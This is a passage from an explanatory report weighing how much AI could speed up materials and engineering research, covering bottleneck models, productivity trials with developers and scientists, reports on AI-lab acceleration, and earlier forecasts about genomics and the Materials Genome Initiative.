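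greatest possible gain = (1 ÷ [*h* × (1 − *s*)])^(1 − 1/*θ*).

When *θ* is −1, the exponent is 2. The middle column below is for the case where all machines become infinitely productive, which Jones assumes in his main examples. The right-hand column uses the same formula for a field where half of the machine spending goes on equipment that doesn't improve.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | All machines infinitely productive | Half of machine spending on unimproved equipment |
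|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| A quarter | 4 | 2.25 |
| Half | 9 | 4 |
| Nine-tenths | 225 | 18 |
| Share needed for a tenfold gain | 53% | 78% |

When AI does nine-tenths of the human work, the unimproved equipment cuts the possible gain from 225 to 18. The equipment matters less when AI does little of that work, because people are then the main bottleneck. A materials laboratory uses furnaces and test rigs as well as computers, so the right-hand column is the better guide to it, although the exact split would differ.

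If AI takes over more than the minimum share of tasks, a finite improvement in its productivity is enough for a tenfold gain. Jones calculates that machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of the human tasks, but only ten times as productive if it takes over 80%. The gain is much smaller if machines take over tasks without getting better at them. If machines do half of all tasks for a third of the spending and then take over the rest at the same average productivity, progress speeds up only 2.25 times.

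Jones applies this to Amodei's forecast. If people still have to do more than half of the tasks they do now, and *θ* is −1, no number of AI geniuses can bring a tenfold gain. The forecast therefore depends on AI being able to do most research tasks, including many in the laboratory. Amodei assumes that the AI he describes can direct experiments and operate equipment, so he and Jones could agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how soon AI will take over laboratory work.

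The formula gives the initial effect. If each further advance is harder to find than the last, the gain shrinks over time.

### Money and waiting time

The second factor of 1.5 depends on money speeding up the remaining tasks. This is reasonable for many of them. For example, a company that needs to test 299 samples can hire more technicians and buy more machines. But a test that holds a sample under load for 5,000 hours takes about seven months regardless of the budget.

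Extra money can speed up a field even when it can't speed up individual projects. Suppose search accounts for a third of the cost of each new alloy, and it becomes almost free. With the same budget, companies could take 1.5 times as many alloys through testing and qualification. Each would still take 13 years, but once the larger group of projects finished, 1.5 times as many alloys would enter use every year. The speed-up would be 1.15 for each project but 1.5 for the field, measured by the number of new alloys.

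That assumes there are enough good candidates and enough customers for them. Jones measures progress per dollar, so his results are better suited to forecasts about a field, such as Amodei's, than to promises to finish a particular reactor or battery sooner.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones takes his main value of *θ* from a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They looked at how research teams' output varied with their members in each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. If one outstanding member could make up for weaker colleagues, *θ* would be high. They found that *θ* was negative in every field and about −1 in the typical one.

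This evidence covers a wide range of research, but Ahmadpoor and Jones compared people with people. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines. That may be right, but studying a team of two chemists doesn't show how well a thousand simulations can replace an experiment. The estimate also reflects how existing teams organised their work, and a laboratory with almost unlimited AI might organise its work differently. Finally, −1 is the value for the median field, so the value for alloys or batteries could be higher or lower.

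The results are sensitive to this number. These figures come from Jones's formula, with machines at a third of spending and infinitely productive at their tasks:

| *θ* | Gain if AI takes over no human tasks | Share of human tasks needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | 1.8 | 70% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 53% |
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 30% |
| −0.2 | 11.4 | None |

Jones offers a second reason to think *θ* is low. Computers already do some important research tasks millions of times faster than people, such as inverting a large matrix, which would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute. Yet progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. He makes the same point about telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

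These examples rule out values of *θ* near 1, but they are less useful for choosing between −1 and −0.2. Suppose a task accounts for 5% of research spending and a machine makes it infinitely productive. By the same formula, progress speeds up by 11% if *θ* is −1 and by 36% if it is −0.2. Neither speed-up would look like an explosion, and the two would be hard to tell apart in the historical record.

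To test this directly, researchers could break real projects into tasks, give teams AI whose ability varies by task, and measure how long the teams take to finish. Jones suggests adapting existing AI tests for this. One of them, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. A version for materials would be more expensive because someone would have to make the samples.

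### Replacing experiments with thought

The most detailed argument for weaker bottlenecks concerns research on AI itself. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much faster AI software could improve if the number of AI researchers grew without limit while the supply of computers stayed fixed. Researchers need computers to run experiments, so the answer depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting.

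Forethought uses an equation like Jones's and treats thinking and computing as equally important. Epoch AI had used an estimate from US manufacturing in the same debate. That estimate corresponds to a *θ* of −0.4, which limits the speed-up to about six times. At −0.2, the limit is 32 times. Forethought thinks the true value is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put the limit above 32 times.

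Some of the paper's reasons apply to any field. Economists usually estimate this parameter from short-run changes in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies by only about a factor of two, so the estimates may not hold for a thousandfold change. Over longer periods, bottlenecks look weaker because companies redesign their work around whatever has become cheap. The data also show the effect of hiring more workers, which may differ from the effect of making workers much smarter.

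Smarter researchers could help a materials laboratory in the same way, by choosing more informative experiments, noticing a failing line of work earlier and needing fewer attempts. The reaction test in which an algorithm beat 50 expert chemists is direct evidence that better decisions can replace experiments, at least when the task is to adjust a known reaction. Choosing which new compound to make is harder, as Di Gianluca and colleagues' low success rate shows.

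Forethought's other reasons depend more on the field. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same computers, so the limit on experiments eases as the research succeeds. They can also learn from small versions of a large model. Similarly, chemists can test many small samples quickly early in a project. But a better alloy doesn't make the next alloy age any faster, and small samples can't show whether a foundry will make the same material in every batch. Forethought itself notes that a factory has no clear equivalent of smaller experiments.

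Simulation is the most complete substitute for an experiment. In AI research, experiments are already computations, and Forethought notes that unlimited AI workers could in principle do the arithmetic themselves. But a simulated alloy only approximates a real one, and more computing power doesn't always remove the error. Simulation can therefore replace many early tests, where a wrong answer wastes a little time, sooner than it can replace the final ones.

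Finally, Forethought argues that researchers need only one successful route. If large experiments are slow, they can look for progress that needs only small ones. The jet engine company, for example, might improve the cooling channels in a blade made from an already qualified alloy and get part of the fuel saving years earlier. The field would move faster on its chosen measure, fuel burned, even though new alloys took as long as ever. If another route is open, a low *θ* for one route can understate how fast a field could go.

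The note describes itself as rough, and its preferred values are based partly on what its author and other AI researchers think they could do with unlimited intelligence. It gives good reasons to doubt that −1 applies everywhere, but little evidence for a value close to zero in materials science, where the slowest steps are least like software.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Speeding up one field of research speeds up the economy by less, because other fields and industries may not keep up. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck. Charles Jones, of Stanford University, and Tonetti study the problem for the United States as a whole in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

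Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is related to *θ* by *θ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. They set *σ* at 0.3, or a *θ* of about −2.3, so their bottlenecks are stronger than Benjamin Jones's. At that value, making a third of the economy infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20%. At a *σ* of 0.5, or a *θ* of −1, it would raise output by 50%, which is the first factor of 1.5 from the research model. The second factor is missing because Jones and Tonetti keep the output of the other tasks fixed instead of moving resources to them.

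One reason for their choice is that computing's share of business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously since 2000. One would expect this if more computing can't easily replace other inputs.

Their account of the past also suggests that how many tasks machines perform matters more than how well they perform them. They estimate that if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. But they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks had become automated each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its exact percentages deserve little weight.

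Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting machines take over research tasks as well as production. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They consider two speeds:

| Scenario | Machines' yearly lead in improvement over people | Economic growth | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues past automation | 3.6 percentage points | Rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075 | Income 13% above the old trend in 2060 |
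| The whole economy changes like the computer industry | 9.5 percentage points | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Income grows without limit before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Each scenario has three possible endings. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, about 3% of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the third, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the slower scenario, the three endings look almost the same for the next 75 years, so even complete automation in the distant future would barely change a forecast for the 2030s.

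Charles Jones presented newer figures in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* in May 2026. Growth in the faster scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13% instead of nearly 10%. That change, within two months, shows how much the result depends on the settings. Both scenarios are about income, so neither gives a speed-up for engineering or materials research.

Much smaller gains would still matter. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times higher than today, instead of about 15 times higher.

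### Critics of the weak-link view

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040. One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in their model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back.

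In the 15-year project, cutting the last stage by a tenth initially shortens the whole project by 6.7%. Once search and testing are faster, the same cut shortens it by 9.5%. This gives the company, and AI developers who want to sell to it, an incentive to shift effort towards qualification. That is a good reason to expect bottlenecks to weaken, but effort doesn't guarantee success. DARPA, for example, never demonstrated its fivefold goal.

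Coey also objects that the model has no separate category for digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human population. It also doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development. He accepts that such changes are far easier to suggest than to build into a working model.

The blog Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that the strength of the bottlenecks matters less than how soon AI takes over the tasks that cause them. Its author expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

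The automated share of tasks could rise faster than past data suggest. If AI took over research tasks as quickly as it has improved at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, it might soon reach the 53% needed for a tenfold gain in Jones's main case. But freelancers deliver those projects as computer files, whereas most of the time in the 15-year project goes into physical work. The blog's forecast depends on robots making similar progress, and its author acknowledges that robot hardware still needs a lot of engineering.

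Robots could build test rigs, fit out production lines and prepare samples around the clock, which would shorten scale-up as well as testing. The blogger still expects bottlenecks after 2030, such as energy supply, but thinks few of them will involve human labour.

In the newer A-Lab, where heating is the bottleneck, cheap robots could build and load more furnaces, so the laboratory could make many more samples a day. But if each recipe depended on the result of the last, 100 recipes at 21 hours each would still take almost three months.

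## What has been measured in whole research organisations

Amdahl's law and Jones's model predict how much a company gains when AI speeds up some of its research tasks. Checking such predictions requires following a real research organisation long enough to see what it produces. Few people have tried, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has disowned the best-known attempt.

### What a good measurement needs

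If a chemical company gives its researchers an AI tool and they file 30% more patents two years later, the tool may have caused none of the rise. The company might have hired more people, or its lawyers might have begun to patent smaller inventions. Comparing these researchers with a similar group without the tool helps separate these causes. If that group filed 15% more patents over the same period, the tool's effect is 1.30 ÷ 1.15 = 1.13, or 13% more patents.

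Random assignment is the best way to make the groups similar. Companies rarely want to permanently deny half their staff a promising tool, so a staggered rollout is often the practical choice. A lottery decides when each team gets the tool, and economists compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. The comparison ends when the last team gets the tool, so a two-year rollout can't show an effect that takes ten years to appear.

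This is a serious limit in materials research because the most important outputs come last. A tool may change the number of candidate materials within weeks and the number of patents within a year or two, but a new material usually takes at least a decade to reach its first use. A study that stops at patents leaves out scale-up and qualification, where much of the gain could be lost.

Comparing companies that chose to adopt AI with companies that didn't is much easier, but it provides weaker evidence. A company with growing sales can afford both AI and more researchers, so it may file more patents than its rivals even if the AI is useless. Economists can adjust for size and past growth, but they can't observe everything that leads a company to adopt early, such as better managers. Comparisons between individual scientists have the same weakness, because the first to use AI may already have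 been the most productive.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

In November 2024 a second-year doctoral student in economics at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), which seemed to meet most of these requirements. It described a large American company whose laboratory developed materials for healthcare, optics and manufacturing. According to the paper, the company introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in three waves, starting in May 2022, and assigned teams to the waves at random. The tool proposed recipes for compounds with requested properties, and the scientists chose which ones to make and test.

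Toner-Rodgers claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. He also claimed a 17% rise in "product innovation", meaning prototypes that contained the new compounds, not products on sale. After allowing for costs, he put the gain in research efficiency at 13 to 15%.

His explanation made these numbers more believable. He wrote that the tool automated 57% of the work of thinking up compounds, which left scientists with more suggestions to judge. In his account, the top tenth of scientists could tell good suggestions from bad ones and raised their output by 81%, while the bottom third wasted time on false leads and gained little. He even reported a downside, with 82% of the scientists saying they were less satisfied with their work.

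Futurism reports that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the paper, and that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, called it "fantastic". The Congressional Research Service cited it in March 2025 and the European Central Bank did so in April, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. MIT had already held a confidential review in early February, after Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked for their guidance, came to doubt the research and reported their concerns.

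On 16 May 2025, MIT stated publicly that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research (letter in *Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). MIT asked the website that hosted the paper to mark it as withdrawn, because the author had not done so himself, and contacted the journal he had submitted it to. He had left the university. Privacy law kept MIT from disclosing the outcome of its review, so the statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the data.

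Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. This applies to the details as well as the headline figures. The paper is not evidence that the best scientists gain the most, although many people had found that plausible. Nor can anyone use the drop from 44% more materials to 17% more prototypes to estimate how much of the gain from a faster search remains after the later steps of a project.

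MIT's finding removes what Toner-Rodgers had presented as the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world R&D, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists. No public trial in a materials or engineering laboratory appears to have replaced that evidence. The experiments with self-driving laboratories and the comparisons of search software provide real evidence, but about the search for a recipe or a structure, not about a whole laboratory's output.

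The Genesis Mission could supply some of the missing evidence. The Department of Energy could follow the teams that narrowly won or narrowly missed funding in its call for proposals, since the two groups should be similar. But the winners would receive money as well as AI, so the department would also need to know what the losing teams spent and which AI tools they used.

### What scientists report

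The broadest recent evidence comes from scientists' own accounts. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of more than 600 scientists, about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research.

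If a scientist can now do a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours, the speed-up is about 1.2 times. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's forecast for desk-based tasks in 2030, and far below the doubling that the Genesis Mission promises. But the survey has no comparison group, and most of the researchers who led it work for Google, which sells AI.

The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent checking AI output, which suggests where the saved time goes. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation, as the weak-link model predicts.

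### Trials with programmers

Software is the best-measured kind of engineering because many tasks take only hours and researchers can randomise them individually. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

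Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Experiment | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
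| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the new data alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, and that the true gain is larger than the table shows. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone.

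The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Including the missing tasks could well have raised the average.

It was also unclear how many hours to count for each task, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR considers its central estimate a poor guide to the real effect and is looking at other designs, including shorter experiments with better pay.

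### Why people misjudge the time they save

In the early 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, so they must have thought it was saving them roughly a fifth of the time. Outside experts' forecasts were no better. A commenter on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, apparently one of the trial's researchers, recalls that expert forecasters were "dramatically over-optimistic" even after learning how much AI experience the developers had.

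A person does each task only once, with AI or without it, and has to guess how long it would have taken the other way. They can easily remember that AI wrote a page of code in a minute and forget the half-hour they spent correcting it. Work that takes less effort may also feel shorter than it was.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do, a second problem that perfect records wouldn't fix. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken much longer by hand but isn't important to the project. Suppose she used to spend 40 hours a week on her main research. Now she spends 30 hours on it, at the old pace, and ten hours building dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.25. But if an hour of building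 dashboards by hand is worth only a tenth of an hour of her main research, those 100 hours count as ten, and her week is worth 40 hours of research, the same as before.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate AI's effect on their speed from its effect on the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

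The value figures may still be too high. METR's trial found that developers worked more slowly with AI during a period that included March 2025, although the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to respond. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

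AI companies have used similar surveys as evidence about their own pace of research. METR (2026) objected in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Altman's remark about scientists' productivity is the same kind of evidence.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

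A speed-up across a whole research organisation is perhaps most likely to be found at an AI company. Its researchers write software, run experiments on computers and can score a new model soon after training it. They also get the newest AI before anyone else.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% at the latest count, with human developers reviewing it. Google also completed one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier. If writing code were the whole job and AI's share took no time, a 75% share would make the work four times as fast.

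Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both accounts could be true. AI could be doing much of the work while the overall pace stays the same, for example if each advance is harder to find than the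 last. The pace may also have changed since October. The October report was a formal assessment of whether AI research had sped up, whereas Kavukcuoglu's remark came without a measurement.

Anthropic's case looks different. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that an index combining many test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

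METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2, and AI multiplied that by 1.6. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change.

This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up a whole research organisation, but it has large gaps. METR compared Anthropic with its own past because there was no similar company without AI. Other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The tests mostly have clear answers, so they may miss the messier abilities that users need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses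 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers can't check it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. Lack of access to these models may partly explain why outsiders disagree, but it doesn't explain why Google, which can see its own internal models, reported no significant change.

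Even a doubling at Anthropic would say little about how much faster a materials company can go, because the slowest steps there are physical.

### More papers, patents and code

Many studies count outputs because products take so long to develop, but AI can raise these counts by making outputs easier to produce without speeding up the research behind them. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use language models to prepare manuscripts. For example, a team that spends five months on the experiments for each result and one month writing it up publishes two papers a year. If AI made writing instant, the team could produce 2.4 results a year, a gain of 20%. If the team also split each result into two papers, it would publish 4.8 papers a year, 140% more than it did originally.

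Patents have a similar weakness, because a company can file several on variations of one compound. A long list of candidate materials is even weaker evidence, because chemists have made very few of those materials.

Code output can mislead in the same way. A reader discussing an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa considered a team that used to spend half its time on work other than coding. If research requires coding and other work in fixed proportions, the team can at most double its useful code output, even if coding becomes instant. If such a team reports five times as much code, it is either writing a lot of code that contributes little or has found ways to substitute code for other work.

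The choice of research questions also matters, and the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported a tilt towards safer ones. A laboratory that replaces a risky search for a new class of battery material with ten small studies of a known one will probably publish more and have a higher success rate, but the field may advance more slowly on the measure that battery makers care about.

### Why later gains may be larger

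The published measurements already lag behind the technology. METR's early trial tested tools from February to June 2025, and METR thought developers were probably gaining more by early 2026. People also need time to learn what a tool does well. According to a comment on Willison's weblog, some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours of use, which the trial couldn't test.

Organisations adapt more slowly than individuals. A laboratory that receives twice as many good candidate materials will see little benefit until it buys the furnaces and hires the people needed to test them. Factories likewise took decades to reorganise around electric motors. A study done in the first year of using an AI tool would include the time spent learning it but miss most of the benefit.

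Some biases make early results too low, but others could make them too high. The first companies to adopt AI may be those with the best data and the most suitable problems, in which case later adopters would gain less. Developers who rely on AI may also become slower without it, which would increase the speed-up measured in a trial even if nobody was producing more than before.

Comparing work with and without AI is getting harder because developers are increasingly unwilling to work without it. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but it expects that even more people would refuse to take part. A materials company that still has teams without AI could run a staggered rollout now, before its researchers become just as unwilling.

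## How earlier forecasts of faster research turned out

Many earlier forecasts of faster research are now old enough to check. Forecasters can use them as a reference class, a set of similar past cases, to estimate how new forecasts will turn out. The choice of cases matters because anyone can find a few famous predictions that failed or a few that came true. A forecast counts here only if it has a date, predicts that a new tool will speed up research or development, and has an outcome that can be checked today. DARPA's fivefold goal for military vehicles nearly qualifies, but DARPA never tested it on a complete vehicle. Two larger efforts, in drugs and in materials, have fuller records.

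### Genomics and the cost of a new drug

During the 1990s, drug companies invested heavily in three new tools. Combinatorial chemistry makes thousands of compounds by joining chemical building blocks in many combinations. High-throughput screening uses robots to test each compound against a protein involved in a disease. Genomics, the study of an organism's full set of genes, gave companies many more proteins to test against.

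In June 2001 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated that a new drug cost $880 million to develop. It said companies that used genomics well could save up to $300 million and two years per drug (*Boston Consulting Group Quantifies Benefits of Genomic Technologies for Streamlined Drug Discovery*, 2001). A month later BCG forecast that genetics could, in the best case, save more than $500 million per drug, over half the total cost, and up to two years, though it expected genetics to arrive more slowly (*Potential for Huge Rewards but High Risks Identified in report on Genetics*, 2001).

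BCG gave no date for the savings and warned that companies would have to make the right decisions to achieve them. But it described the genomics tools as already available, so the savings should have appeared by now.

Costs rose instead. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost per drug for the largest companies at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, a rise of about 50% after adjusting for US inflation. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the industry, puts it at more than $3.5 billion. BCG's forecast of $580 million is just over $1 billion in 2025 prices. The three sources count costs differently, but those differences are unlikely to hide a saving of a third. Deloitte also reports that development times lengthened during the 2010s. In 2011, BCG's *Can R&D Be Fixed?* acknowledged that the industry's research had on average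 become worse at creating value.

In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Drug approvals per dollar fell even though research tools had greatly improved. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell and three colleagues estimated that combinatorial chemistry had raised the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold.

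Scannell gives two main reasons. First, old drugs become cheap when their patents expire, so a new drug has to beat a good, inexpensive one. This pushes companies towards diseases that lack good treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Second, laboratory tests and animal models for those diseases are poor predictors of what will work in people.

A poor test can cancel the benefit of a fast one. Suppose a company tests *N* compounds and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and true effects follow normal distributions, then

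average true effect of the chosen compound = *ρ* × *m*(*N*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the score and the effect in patients, and *m*(*N*) is the average highest value among *N* random draws. Effects are in standard deviations above the average compound. For 100 compounds *m* is 2.5, and for 10,000 it is 3.85. With a correlation of 0.5, testing a hundred times as many compounds raises the result from 1.25 to 1.93. If the correlation then drops to 0.33, the whole gain disappears.

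The trend has improved since about 2010. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports 60% more drug approvals in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade. Scannell attributes part of the improvement to modern genetics, which helps companies find patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause and build better tests for it. Many of these diseases are rare, so each new drug has fewer eligible patients.

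Genomics did help, but about a decade late and mostly in a narrower area. Deloitte estimates that returns on research at the largest companies fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* finds no sustained turnaround, largely because too many drugs still fail in late trials. BCG correctly identified failures as the main expense, at 75% of the total, but was too optimistic about how far genomics would reduce them. Costs might have risen even faster without the new tools, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

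### The Materials Genome Initiative

In June 2011 President Obama announced the Materials Genome Initiative, a programme to help businesses "discover, develop, and deploy new materials twice as fast". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the agencies that run the programme, records this aim in *The First Five Years of the Materials Genome Initiative* (2016). The programme's founding document also promised "a fraction of the cost". The initiative was designed to combine computer models, shared data and experiments, so it is the closest precedent for today's forecasts about AI and materials.

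By 2023 the agencies had invested more than $1 billion. In *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023), a National Academies committee praised the science in the part of the programme run by the National Science Foundation, a US research funder. But the committee still described doubling the speed of materials deployment as a goal to reach, and it urged closer work with industry.

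Scott, Walsh and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed estimate of the possible gain in *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure*. Using interviews with more than 120 industry experts, they estimated that a new material takes an average of 10.2 years to reach the market, and that better data, models and test facilities could cut this to 6.6 years. Even with all these improvements, projects would run about 1.5 times as fast, which is short of the initiative's target.

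Experts estimated that the savings in money would be larger. The cost per successful material would fall by 71%, and companies would need to start only 5 projects, instead of 9.8, for each material that reached the market. These figures are opinions about a possible future, so they don't measure what the initiative achieved.

NIST also followed one material through the whole process. Ferrium M54 is a very strong steel that the company QuesTek designed by computer for the US Navy. Its first use was in the arm that holds a training jet's landing hook, which catches a cable on an aircraft carrier's deck. NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study* gives these times, with some overlap and one gap between stages:

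| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Design | About 8 months |
| Development | About 28 months |
| Manufacturing trials and approval | About 54 months |
| First production order | About 16 months |
| Whole project, January 2007 to December 2015 | 9 years |

If design had taken no time, the project would have been about 1.08 times as fast. The two main delays were waits for the next round of government funding and for a turn on other companies' production equipment.

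Modelling did save time in one of the later stages. Standard strength values for aircraft metals require samples from ten production lots. QuesTek used data from three large batches to predict these values, which gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for test parts before the official values were ready.

NIST presents the steel as achieving the initiative's goal of a new material in under ten years. However, the project began four years before the initiative and used QuesTek's own databases. The speed-up also depends on the endpoint chosen. QuesTek counts about six years from conception to use on an aircraft, while NIST counts nine years to the end of the first production order. Compared with the usual 10 to 20 years, development was 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast by NIST's count and 1.7 to 3.3 times as fast by QuesTek's.

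Friedersdorf and Warren (2025), two officials who work on the programme, write in *Accelerating Materials Innovation* that it has worked best for metals, where engineers have 50 years of good models, and for new materials that closely resemble old ones. They say polymers are harder and a lack of experimental data remains the critical bottleneck. They cite alloys developed in a fraction of the usual time but give no average for materials as a whole. Goyal (2025), in *Guest Editor's Note*, still describes the programme as "poised" to transform the field.

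If the initiative had halved development time for materials in general, those begun in 2011 would have reached the market between 2016 and 2021, and the effect should be visible by now. No review reports such an effect, but nobody seems to have tracked enough materials to rule out a smaller gain.

### Electric motors and computers

Drug companies and materials laboratories may simply have needed more time to adapt. The best-known evidence for such delays comes from factories and offices, so it doesn't meet the rule for choosing cases, but it affects how to interpret the cases that do.

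In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared electric power with computing. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

Early electric factories also changed little. In steam-powered factories, an engine had turned one long shaft, and belts carried power from it to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Most waited to make this change until their old buildings and equipment wore out. David linked about half of the jump in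 manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to this change.

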